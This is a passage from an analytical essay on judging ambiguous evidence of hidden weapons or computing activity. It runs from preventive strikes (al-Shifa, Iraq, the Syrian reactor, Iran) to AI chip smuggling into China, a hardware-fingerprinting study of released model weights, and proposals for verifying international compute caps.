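The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already made a similar argument about environmental law in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). In its strong form, the precautionary principle calls for regulating an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein called the principle "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so applying it consistently would forbid them all. It seems to give guidance only when people notice some risks and overlook others.

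Sunstein extended the argument to Cheney in his 2007 book *Worst-Case Scenarios*. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he pointed out that Cheney did not apply his own rule to climate change, which also carries a small chance of catastrophe.

Sunstein also thinks that strong emotion makes people neglect probability. In an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people would typically pay about $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only about $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid losing $20, they would pay about $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. A vivid image such as a nuclear explosion may have a similar effect on officials.

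One reply is to limit the one percent doctrine to irreversible catastrophes. This avoids paralysis if only one option could lead to such a catastrophe, but preventive attacks often carry grave risks of their own. Cheney's inconsistency about climate change is a weaker objection, since a good rule can have an inconsistent advocate. His defenders could say that preventing climate change costs more, or that terrorists, unlike the climate, exploit hesitation. But the first defence depends on the cost of acting, which the doctrine ignores. Sunstein accepts strong precautions against low-probability catastrophes, provided that governments also weigh what the precautions would cost.

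### The factory in Khartoum

American officials had acted on uncertain evidence of this kind before Cheney stated his rule. In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan and at al-Shifa, a medicine factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The CIA had reported that soil from near the factory contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX.

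According to the 9/11 Commission, Mary McCarthy of the White House staff first advised that the government needed "much better intelligence" on the factory. She called its link to bin Laden "rather uncertain". Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, told the commission that he had imagined sparing the factory and then learning of a nerve gas attack on the New York subway two weeks later. In a 1998 article quoted by The Washington Times (2005), he wrote that failing to act would have been "the height of irresponsibility".

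Berger's subway example covers the harm of failing to stop a real attack, but leaves out the harm of destroying an innocent factory and whether there was time to check. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that the sample was collected two months before the attack and analyzed a month later, which left the CIA about a month to try to get a second sample.

In April 2000 President Clinton asked whether the factory had been the wrong target. *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*, which Clarke and McCarthy (2000) drafted for Berger, defended the strike but showed how much the case depended on one soil sample. Before the strike, officials had inferred, partly from the sample, that al-Shifa belonged to Sudan's Military Industries Corporation, which oversaw chemical weapons work. They linked the factory to bin Laden largely through his money in the corporation. The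 sample therefore supported both the claim that the factory was making a weapon and the claim that bin Laden was involved, and both claims were much weaker if it was contaminated.

Sources later told American intelligence that the factory's new owner, whom officials had not known about when they bombed it, was a front for bin Laden, though others denied it. An article in The New York Review of Books cited former al-Qaeda member Jamal al-Fadl's court testimony about chemical weapons work in Khartoum as partial corroboration, but that testimony supports a claim about the city more than about the factory. Clinton and his advisers told the 9/11 Commission that they still thought the strike was right, but the commission found that no independent evidence had emerged to corroborate the CIA's assessment.

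The missiles killed a night watchman and destroyed a source of medicines for a poor country. The commission also thought that the weakness of the al-Shifa evidence, the failure to kill bin Laden and the political scandal surrounding Clinton probably affected later decisions about using force against bin Laden. Striking on doubtful evidence can thus make a government more likely to miss a later chance to act against a real threat.

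### Iraq and the Syrian reactor

Intelligence agencies had told leaders before the 2003 invasion that Iraq almost certainly had banned weapons, so the invasion was not strictly a decision to act on a 1% chance. But a leader who applied Cheney's rule would have found the UN inspections almost irrelevant. If the leader started with a 30% probability that Iraq had a weapons programme, a search that found nothing would lower it below 1% only if the search had a nearly 98% chance of detecting a real programme. No inspectorate could promise that for a whole country. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

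Four years later, the Bush administration demanded more evidence. In April 2007 Meir Dagan, the head of Israel's Mossad intelligence service, told Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, about a nearly finished reactor at al-Kibar in the Syrian desert, according to Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*. North Korea had helped develop it.

CIA director Michael Hayden had a team study the evidence for months. An article by the journalist Bob Woodward, reproduced by Arms Control Wonk (2011), cited a participant in the White House meetings who said Hayden had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had worked together on it, medium confidence that North Korea had built it, and low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. Cheney argued for an American strike. Bush declined, and later wrote in his memoirs that he could not justify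 attacking unless the agencies said it was a weapons programme. He preferred to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it.

"Low confidence" describes how well the evidence supports a judgement, not how likely the judgement is to be true. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* reports that the agencies had found no plant in the area for extracting plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel, and no source of fresh fuel. An analyst can still think a bomb programme is the most plausible explanation for a hidden reactor while having little direct evidence of such a programme. The Los Angeles Times' *Cloak and stagger* called the agencies' conclusion bizarre, because the reactor was modelled on one that had made plutonium for North Korean bombs. In Ynetnews' *Ex-CIA director*, Hayden says he told Bush that the reactor was part of a weapons programme.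 The two accounts conflict, though he may have given his own judgement and then the strength of the evidence for it.

Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, was among the early doubters, according to NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and cleared the site. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that it was "very likely" a reactor, which Syria should have declared. The main factual charge was therefore probably correct, but it remains unproven that Syria meant to make bombs.

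Israel and the United States could reasonably choose differently on the same evidence. A Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel more, and Bush had troops next door in Iraq who might have suffered if Syria retaliated. Waiting until the reactor was running would also have made bombing it much more harmful, because a strike before it held fuel would release little radioactivity. Israel did not publicly admit the strike for years, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. The CIA analysts who had feared all-out war turned out to be wrong, but that does not show the risk was small.

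### The attacks on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran had clearly failed to meet its obligations to inspectors, as the IAEA's board found the day before the first attack. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) gives the agency's estimate that Iran then held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. By the agency's usual yardstick, that was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it to about 90%. Enriching enough for the first bomb could have taken weeks.

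Neither fact showed that Iran had decided to build a bomb. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that the agencies judged that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. President Trump said in June she was wrong. Israel said Iran was secretly working on a weapon. Days after the bombing began, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

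If Iran could enrich the uranium within weeks and hide it, waiting for proof that it had decided to build a bomb might have left too little time to respond. This short breakout time was the argument for attacking. The case for waiting was that inspectors, who visited Iranian facilities almost daily according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), would probably have noticed a rush to build a bomb at a declared plant.

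On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there the next day. The bombing prevented the visit, and Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. Advocates of the attack could cite the plant as a sign of how much Iran had kept from inspectors, while opponents could reply that inspectors were about to see it.

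The attacks damaged Iran's nuclear plants but also ended most inspections. The United States and Israel attacked again from 28 February 2026, killing Khamenei in the first strikes. Intense fighting wound down in April without a settlement. In a report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not verify the location or condition of the enriched uranium. Grossi said in October that there was no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. That is mildly reassuring, but satellite images might not reveal a small underground plant.

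The IAEA says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted uranium from peaceful use. This describes what inspectors can see, and it would be true whether Iran was hiding the uranium to build a bomb or only to protect it from further attack.

Iran says it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September for failing to comply. Both rounds of attacks on Iran followed IAEA findings. A state that expects a finding of noncompliance to lead to bombing has more reason to keep inspectors out, even if it has nothing to hide.

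The political scientist Scott Silverstone argues that most preventive wars have created the danger they were meant to avert, by producing hostility and a desire for revenge (Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019)). For example, Braut-Hegghammer found that Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. The bombing of Syria's Al-Kibar reactor is a counterexample, since nobody has shown that Syria rebuilt it. It is too early to tell which case Iran will resemble.

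### Why a mistaken war can be rational

A government can reason correctly and still attack an innocent state. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) explains how, using a game between a state that may be arming and a rival that may attack it first. If the rival can see everything, the state knows that it could never finish a programme big enough to provoke an attack, so it does not start one and there is no war. If the state might be able to arm unseen, it is tempted to finish a weapon before the rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, even if the state is not arming.

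The following simplified version shows how the result depends on the size of the feared shift in power. Let *S* be the rival's loss if the other state arms undisturbed, and *C* the cost to the rival of an attack, which always stops the programme. If the probability that the state is arming is *p*, attacking is better when *pS* is greater than *C*, or:

*p* > *C* / *S*

This is the earlier threshold formula with *F* = *C* and *M* = *S* − *C*. A 1% threshold is right only if the feared loss is 100 times the cost of the war. If *S* is smaller than *C*, the rival never attacks, so the state can arm in peace.

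Now suppose the state gains 10 from a finished weapon, loses 4 by building it, and loses 10 if attacked. If the rival attacks only when it detects a programme, the state gains from arming only if the chance of detection is below 30%. If that chance is 20% and there are no false signs, the only equilibrium is one where the state arms occasionally and the rival attacks in a third of the cases where it has detected nothing. The table gives the average result for 1,000 such cases.

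| Feared loss (*S*) | States that arm | Attacks on arming states | Attacks on innocent states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the cost of attacking | 238 | 111 | 254 |
| 20 times | 62 | 29 | 313 |
| 100 times | 12 | 6 | 329 |

When the feared shift in power is larger, fewer states risk arming, and a larger share of attacks hit innocent states. Each attack was still rational given what the rival knew, because the probability of a programme had just reached the threshold *C*/*S*. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. A more effective attack lowers the threshold, as a larger feared shift does.

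The numbers in this table are invented, and real governments attack far less often than it implies. Its most useful lesson is that if the chance of detecting a programme rose from 20% to above 30%, no state would arm and the rival would have no reason to attack. Inspections can therefore prevent both kinds of error, and losing them, as in Iran, makes both more likely.

The model assumes that the rival knows how much it would lose in a war. Many American officials expected the war in Iraq to be short and cheap, so their threshold for attacking would have been too low even if they had estimated the probability of cheating correctly. Expecting heavy losses raises the threshold. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon but negotiated instead, partly because a war could have killed hundreds of thousands of people in and around Seoul.

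## Judging claims about smuggled chips and hidden compute in China

The dispute over smuggled AI chips concerns American export rules, not a treaty, but it is still an ongoing test of how to judge hidden activity from ambiguous evidence, because much of the evidence is public and some of it appeared only after the accusations. So far, the suspicions have been largely correct.

The claim that China trains its AI on smuggled chips combines several claims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

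| Claim | Best public evidence | Judgement in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted chips have reached China | Guilty pleas, Chinese company filings and purchasing records | Established |
| Named laboratories have used restricted chips | Numerical traces in the models they published | Very strong for DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, strong for MiniMax and Ant Group |
| Those laboratories held the chips unlawfully | American officials' statements and press reports | Plausible but unproven |
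| The total is large | Estimates from indictments, trade data and online listings | Very likely above 100,000 chips, but the range is wide |

### What the courts have heard

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. The scheme involved exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors have since brought larger cases, but those have not yet gone beyond charges.

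The largest case involves Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two other people connected to the company with conspiring to ship servers worth $2.5 billion to Chinese customers, according to FDD (2026), an American think tank that favours tough policy towards China. The indictment did not name Super Micro. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, the group sold the servers to OBON, a Bangkok company supposedly building data centres in Thailand, and sent them on to China. They allegedly used a hair dryer to peel the labels off real servers, then stuck the labels on dummies to fool inspectors.

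| Case | Allegation | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | Smuggled H100s and H200s | At least $160 million, including attempts | Guilty pleas, 2025 |
| Super Micro associates | Sent servers to China through Southeast Asia | $510 million or $2.5 billion, depending on the account | Indictment, March 2026 |
| Greg Lui, California | Shipped servers through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork | More than $300 million | Arrest, October 2026 |
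| Several people in Taiwan | Smuggled 74 servers to China | About $40 million | Charges, August 2026 |

Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* adds that prosecutors say Lui's buyers included the Chinese government. It also reports that Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in September over Nvidia's B300 chips, which are from Blackwell, the newest generation in these cases. The nine may include the people charged in August.

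An American indictment is good evidence, since about nine in ten federal defendants plead guilty and very few are acquitted. The amounts are less certain. GZERO Media reports that the Super Micro group illegally sent $510 million worth of servers to China. The larger figure may cover everything the group sold to OBON, whether or not prosecutors can trace it to China.

American officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have been suspicious of OBON because OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data centre space that its purchases required. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan was not a red flag, and that such companies use servers to raise money for buildings. That can happen, but a buyer who expects to run the servers has a strong reason to secure electricity first, because chips lose value while they sit idle. So a customer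 without electricity is more likely to be a front than one with it, and an inspector could find out by switching on the machines.

Taiwanese authorities say that smugglers moved AI servers with forklifts and shipping containers, although Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, had insisted that the servers were too big to smuggle. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers declared as computer parts at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026. The seizure shows how an exporter can hide AI servers in ordinary trade, though those servers got no further than Malaysia.

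Chinese records are some of the best evidence, because the people who wrote them had no reason to help American prosecutors. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so buyers can be open about it. GZERO Media reports that public records show Chinese universities and research institutes buying restricted Nvidia chips throughout 2025 and 2026, and C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, also traces university purchases. An assessor still has to check the model and date of each purchase, because the United States now allows Nvidia to sell the H200 in China and a university with an H200 may have bought it lawfully.

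### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed International is a cloud computing company in Singapore whose Malaysian subsidiary rents space in data centres in Malaysia. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found Megaspeed had ordered nearly $12 billion worth of Nvidia chips on behalf of Chinese companies between March 2024 and June 2025. The records covered several hundred thousand chips but did not show how many arrived. A chip ordered for a Chinese customer could also have stayed in Malaysia while the customer used it over the internet.

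The evidence from Shanghai is firmer, but concerns far fewer chips. Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, founded Shanghai Longteng a decade ago. Longteng later borrowed money against its servers and had to describe them in filings to the Chinese government. According to Engadget's *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips*, the filings list 22 Dell servers with H800 chips and 52 Super Micro servers with H100s or H200s. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 600. A borrower has little reason to list machines that a lender could inspect and find missing, so the filings are strong evidence that the chips were in Shanghai. The filings do not establish that Alice Huang obtained the chips. She had left Longteng by 2017, and a woman identified as her sister became its majority owner.

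American officials suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November after reports of his relationship with her. The scandal probably made people more willing to believe the worst about Megaspeed, but whether she was a spy is a separate question from where the company's chips went. Singapore's authorities said they had insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence, but they are still investigating the company, which denies wrongdoing (Barik, *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI*). Nvidia and Jensen Huang have said that Megaspeed's data centres are legitimate and that Nvidia staff inspected them (UA.News, *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models*).

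American agencies also disagreed about how much evidence they needed. On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months, and blamed the Commerce Department for not doing so. Commerce has since added the company to its trade blacklist. A listing requires only reasonable cause to believe that a company threatens American interests, a much lower standard than a criminal court's, so it is weak evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

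### How many chips

The most careful public estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. It estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China.

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, not a chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts divide a chip's peak speed on low-precision arithmetic by that of an H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one H100-equivalent. Press accounts often treat H100-equivalents as chips. Mahadik's *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* attributes to Epoch AI a figure of two million smuggled chips, well above the top of Epoch AI's own range. Two million is close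 to the total for China's compute implied by Epoch AI's median estimate, so someone may have confused smuggled compute with total compute.

Epoch AI started from indictments and investigative reporting, which point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, and then allowed for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate implies that prosecutors and journalists have already found signs of almost half the smuggled chips. If they have found signs of only a fifth, the total is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

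The bottom of the range is about the same as the documented count, so it is only as reliable as the allegations behind that count. Epoch AI's separate work on Malaysian trade implies a price of about $21,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the two figures for the Super Micro case, $2.5 billion and $510 million, would buy about 120,000 and 24,000 H100-equivalents. Choosing the wrong figure for this one case could move the documented count by almost a third.

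The Malaysian evidence comes from customs data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. According to Barik, the two countries recorded roughly the same number of machines but different values. Smugglers would produce this pattern if they declared AI servers as cheap equipment when leaving Malaysia, where the true value might attract attention, and declared their real value in China, where importing them was legal. The gap also shrank sharply after Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports in July 2025.

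Epoch AI cautions that the trade data alone do not prove smuggling. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as differences in how they record goods in transit. An assessor could check for such reasons by comparing Malaysia's server figures with those of other trading partners that have no need to smuggle. Epoch AI estimates that the suspicious trade represents about 150,000 H100-equivalents. Adding these to the 300,000 from indictments and press reports could count some servers twice.

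An earlier estimate, from June 2025, was much less certain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had been smuggled into China in 2024, according to *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) from CNAS, the Washington think tank that published their work. One of their inputs was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable. If two traders on average advertised each batch, for example, the true stock would be half as large.

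These estimates rely on some of the same news stories and court papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They all suggest that smuggling goes well beyond a few suitcases of chips, but the evidence does not support a precise estimate of the share of China's compute that comes from smuggled chips.

### How a finished model reveals a chip

Until November 2026, the claim that particular Chinese laboratories had used Blackwell chips depended on officials and unnamed sources. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, then published technical evidence from the models themselves. Several Chinese laboratories release their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for anyone to download. DePue's method works as follows:

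1. Before training, software fills the weights with random-looking numbers. It calculates them from a single number, called the seed, so the same seed always produces the same sequence.
2. The chip divides this job among many parallel workers. How many depends on the chip's processing units, of which Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the Blackwell GB200 and GB300 have 152. The number of workers determines where each number lands.
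3. Training changes most of the weights but leaves a few alone, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training text.
4. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that would reproduce these surviving numbers. He then tested the best candidates on weights he had kept out of the search.

In a simplified example from Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, one worker's numbers land in positions 1, 49 and 97 if 48 workers share the job, and in positions 1, 41 and 81 if 40 do.

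The clearest result concerns DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in April 2026. DePue ran the software on a real B300 and reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights bit for bit. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) ("Fingerprints of banned Nvidia Blackwell found in Chinese AI models") reports that another 16 rows matched closely and that training had partly altered the remaining eight. An H100, from the Hopper generation, reproduced none of the rows. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, while the B300 failed to reproduce them.

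Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* identifies six models with Blackwell patterns: two from DeepSeek, two from Moonshot AI, and one each from MiniMax and Ant Group. Moonshot developed one of its models from the other, so there were probably only five original training runs. A search of six trillion combinations will produce some accidental matches, and DePue calculated that the best of these would be about 8 standard deviations above chance. The strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above chance.

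He also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. That result alone is not conclusive, because a method that was wrong one time in ten would still get all 24 right about 8% of the time. The exact matches on physical chips are much better evidence, particularly since the wrong chip never produced one.

The method did not flag every Chinese laboratory. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun had Hopper patterns. These patterns are weak evidence about whether the chips were legal, because the H800, which Nvidia designed for sale to China, leaves the same pattern as the restricted H100.

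### From starting values to training

The fingerprint identifies the kind of chip that created a model's starting values. A laboratory could then train the model on another kind, but it would usually have no reason to, since the software normally creates these values at the start of the training job. Mixed cases exist, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, in which most weights started on Hopper and a small part started on Blackwell. The six models were probably trained on Blackwell, but this is less certain than the fingerprints themselves.

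DePue also tested whether the chips could have come from AMD. AMD's MI300X has 304 processing units, and with only 148 or 152 switched on it produces the same layouts as Blackwell. But AMD and Nvidia chips round some numbers differently. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DePue found 377 surviving values for which the two would give different results, and 363 matched Nvidia while none matched AMD. He could not apply this check to the other five models. For those, an AMD explanation would require a laboratory to switch off about half of every chip in the same unusual way. Even then, the laboratory would have used restricted hardware, because the United States also limits exports of these AMD chips to China.

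The estimated number of chips is much less reliable. DePue used each model's size and training data to calculate how much computation its training needed, then divided that by what a Blackwell chip could do in two or three months at 35% of its top speed. At half that speed, a laboratory would need twice as many chips. One version of his figures totals 6,600 to 9,250 chips for the five runs, while Barik and other press accounts give about 12,000. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that the researchers were not confident in these numbers. The five runs cannot confirm Epoch AI's total, because even if each Blackwell chip counted as three H100s, 12,000 of them would be only about 5% of its median estimate.

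### DeepSeek's 50,000 chips

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American company Scale AI, said in a television interview that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which the United States had barred from export to China. DeepSeek had disclosed using 2,048 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3. The two figures measure different things, because a company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 for one training run, but many people took the gap as a sign of concealment.

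The research firm SemiAnalysis soon published its own estimate of about 50,000 Hopper chips, but stressed that these were not all H100s. The total included models Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China. DeepSeek's parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, had also bought more than 10,000 earlier A100 chips by mid-2022, before the United States restricted them, according to a Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

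Later evidence supports DeepSeek's disclosure. DePue's arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for the DeepSeek-V3 run, and the model's fingerprint matches Hopper chips. The fingerprinting method cannot tell an H100 from an H800, so it does not rule out that DeepSeek also had many H100s, but no public evidence has established that it held 50,000 of them. The Blackwell fingerprints in DeepSeek's 2026 models do not show that Wang was right either, since they concern a newer chip, a later period and probably a few thousand chips.

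### Were the chips held unlawfully?

A Blackwell chip leaves the same fingerprint whether it runs in Malaysia or Shanghai. DePue says his findings do not establish where the chips were, how the laboratories got access to them or whether anyone broke export controls.

Suppose that before the study an analyst thought there was a 40% chance that Moonshot had used no Blackwell chips, a 30% chance that it had rented them lawfully abroad, and a 30% chance that it had held them unlawfully. The fingerprint nearly rules out the first possibility, so by Bayes' rule each of the others rises to about 50%. A more precise fingerprint would not change that split. An analyst who read the study as proof of smuggling would be ruling out lawful rental, which nothing in the study justifies.

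Lawful rental is a realistic explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* found no law against Chinese companies renting Blackwell chips abroad. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia, used Nvidia chips in data centres there, and planned to bring the finished models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report, according to Fortune (2025). The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for the Chinese company ByteDance. That is three times DePue's larger estimate for all five training runs, but the report does not show that the four flagged laboratories had access to the chips.

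Some arrangements abroad are still unlawful. Kasanmascheff notes that Commerce Department guidance from May 2026 applies licensing requirements to exports to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the recipient is. A Chinese laboratory's subsidiary could therefore break American rules by buying Blackwell chips in Malaysia, while the laboratory could apparently rent the same chips from a foreign owner. *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) describes another route, found by CBS News, in which Chinese-owned companies in the United States bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia.

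American officials have made the stronger accusation. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used more GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. Four months later, DePue found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched the GB200 and GB300. This independent finding makes Kratsios's sources more credible. But it confirms only the type of chip, which would be the same whether Moonshot trained K3 on the servers it acquired or on the chips in Thailand. It does not help show whether Moonshot owned the servers or whether they were in China.

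The Information, an American technology publication, reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had acquired about 2,000 smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia has dismissed such reports as "far-fetched". DeepSeek's next major models showed signs of Blackwell use, so the report was probably right that DeepSeek had access to the chips. The claim that they were smuggled still depends on The Information's sources.

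### Replies and outside checks

Outside checks of the fingerprint study are incomplete. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese report, reports that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but DePue did not name them. Their companies compete with the labs he flagged, so an open check would be more persuasive. As of 14 November, the public code covered only five sets of weights and left out DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro. By that date, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

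The study is nevertheless easy to challenge. The weights are public, and a laboratory could embarrass DePue by reproducing its own starting values on a permitted chip. The Vanguard reported soon after the study that it had found no comment from the companies. Their silence is little evidence of whether they held the chips unlawfully, because a laboratory that had rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia would also have a reason to keep quiet. Confirming the rental would encourage Washington to close that route. The Commerce Department moved to do so in November, but a new rule would not make earlier rentals unlawful.

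A laboratory that rented its chips could answer a smuggling charge with its lease, invoices and the data centre's operating records. A smuggler would find it hard to forge these so that they matched the owner's accounts. The American government could ask for them without publishing its intelligence. A refusal would justify more suspicion than the laboratory's silence does now, though companies also keep contracts private for commercial reasons.

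The fingerprints may soon become less useful. DePue found none in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later model. A developer could erase the pattern with almost no effort by creating the starting values on an ordinary processor, whether to hide its hardware or for unrelated reasons. Analysts who took a missing fingerprint as a sign of concealment would repeat the mistake of those who read the empty searches in Iraq the same way.

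## Judging ambiguous computing activity under an AI cap

In the dispute over smuggled chips, analysts have had years to compare court records, customs data and finished models. Under a compute cap, a government might have only weeks to decide whether a rival was cheating. It would also have evidence that nobody has now, because the parties would have agreed to let inspectors monitor their computers. Researchers have worked out in some detail what that monitoring might involve, but no government has adopted their proposals.

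### What a monitoring state would see

The fullest general plan comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Most of them work at RAND, an American research institute. They describe six "layers" of evidence about what thousands of AI chips are doing:

- logs from security features built into the chips
- devices that copy the data passing between chips
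- sensors that measure power use, backed by re-running some of the recorded work on a trusted computer
- reports from whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually be enough on its own. The layers that rely on people could start soonest. A determined state could probably defeat the technical layers until engineers have done much more research.

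How much a monitor needs to see depends on the rule. If the agreement caps the chips a state may own, monitors only have to count the declared chips and look for hidden ones. If it caps the size of training runs, they also have to find out what the declared chips are doing.

The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft treaty written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute believes that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval for any above 10<sup>22</sup>. By the paper's figures, training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the limit is below what at least one existing model used.

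Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be kept in a declared and monitored building. Each state gives the treaty's technical body a register of these chips, with serial numbers where available, and updates it at least every 90 days. A state that receives a question about its conduct must acknowledge it within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the United States and China both approve a challenge inspection, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours.

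*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 further tools for policing a ban on AI research, including search warrants, resident auditors and signed statements from employees. Most would give monitors documents and testimony, which can be as ambiguous as a power reading. For example, auditors could look for models that have become more capable than their declared training explains, but an old model sometimes performs better because users have found a better way to prompt it.

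### How long a forbidden run would take

Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for one another. Suppose each chip averages 35% of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Ten thousand chips then perform 3.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2.9 million seconds, or about 33 days.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the site's 10,000 chips alone would need up to 7 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s and their supporting equipment, so the whole site would need about 13 megawatts. That is roughly what 11,000 American homes use. An aluminium smelter making 250,000 tonnes a year needs about thirty times as much, or 400 megawatts. The site would not stand out among data centres either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate that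 between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts.

The last column of this table gives the judgement of Scher and colleagues. The other figures follow from the assumptions above.

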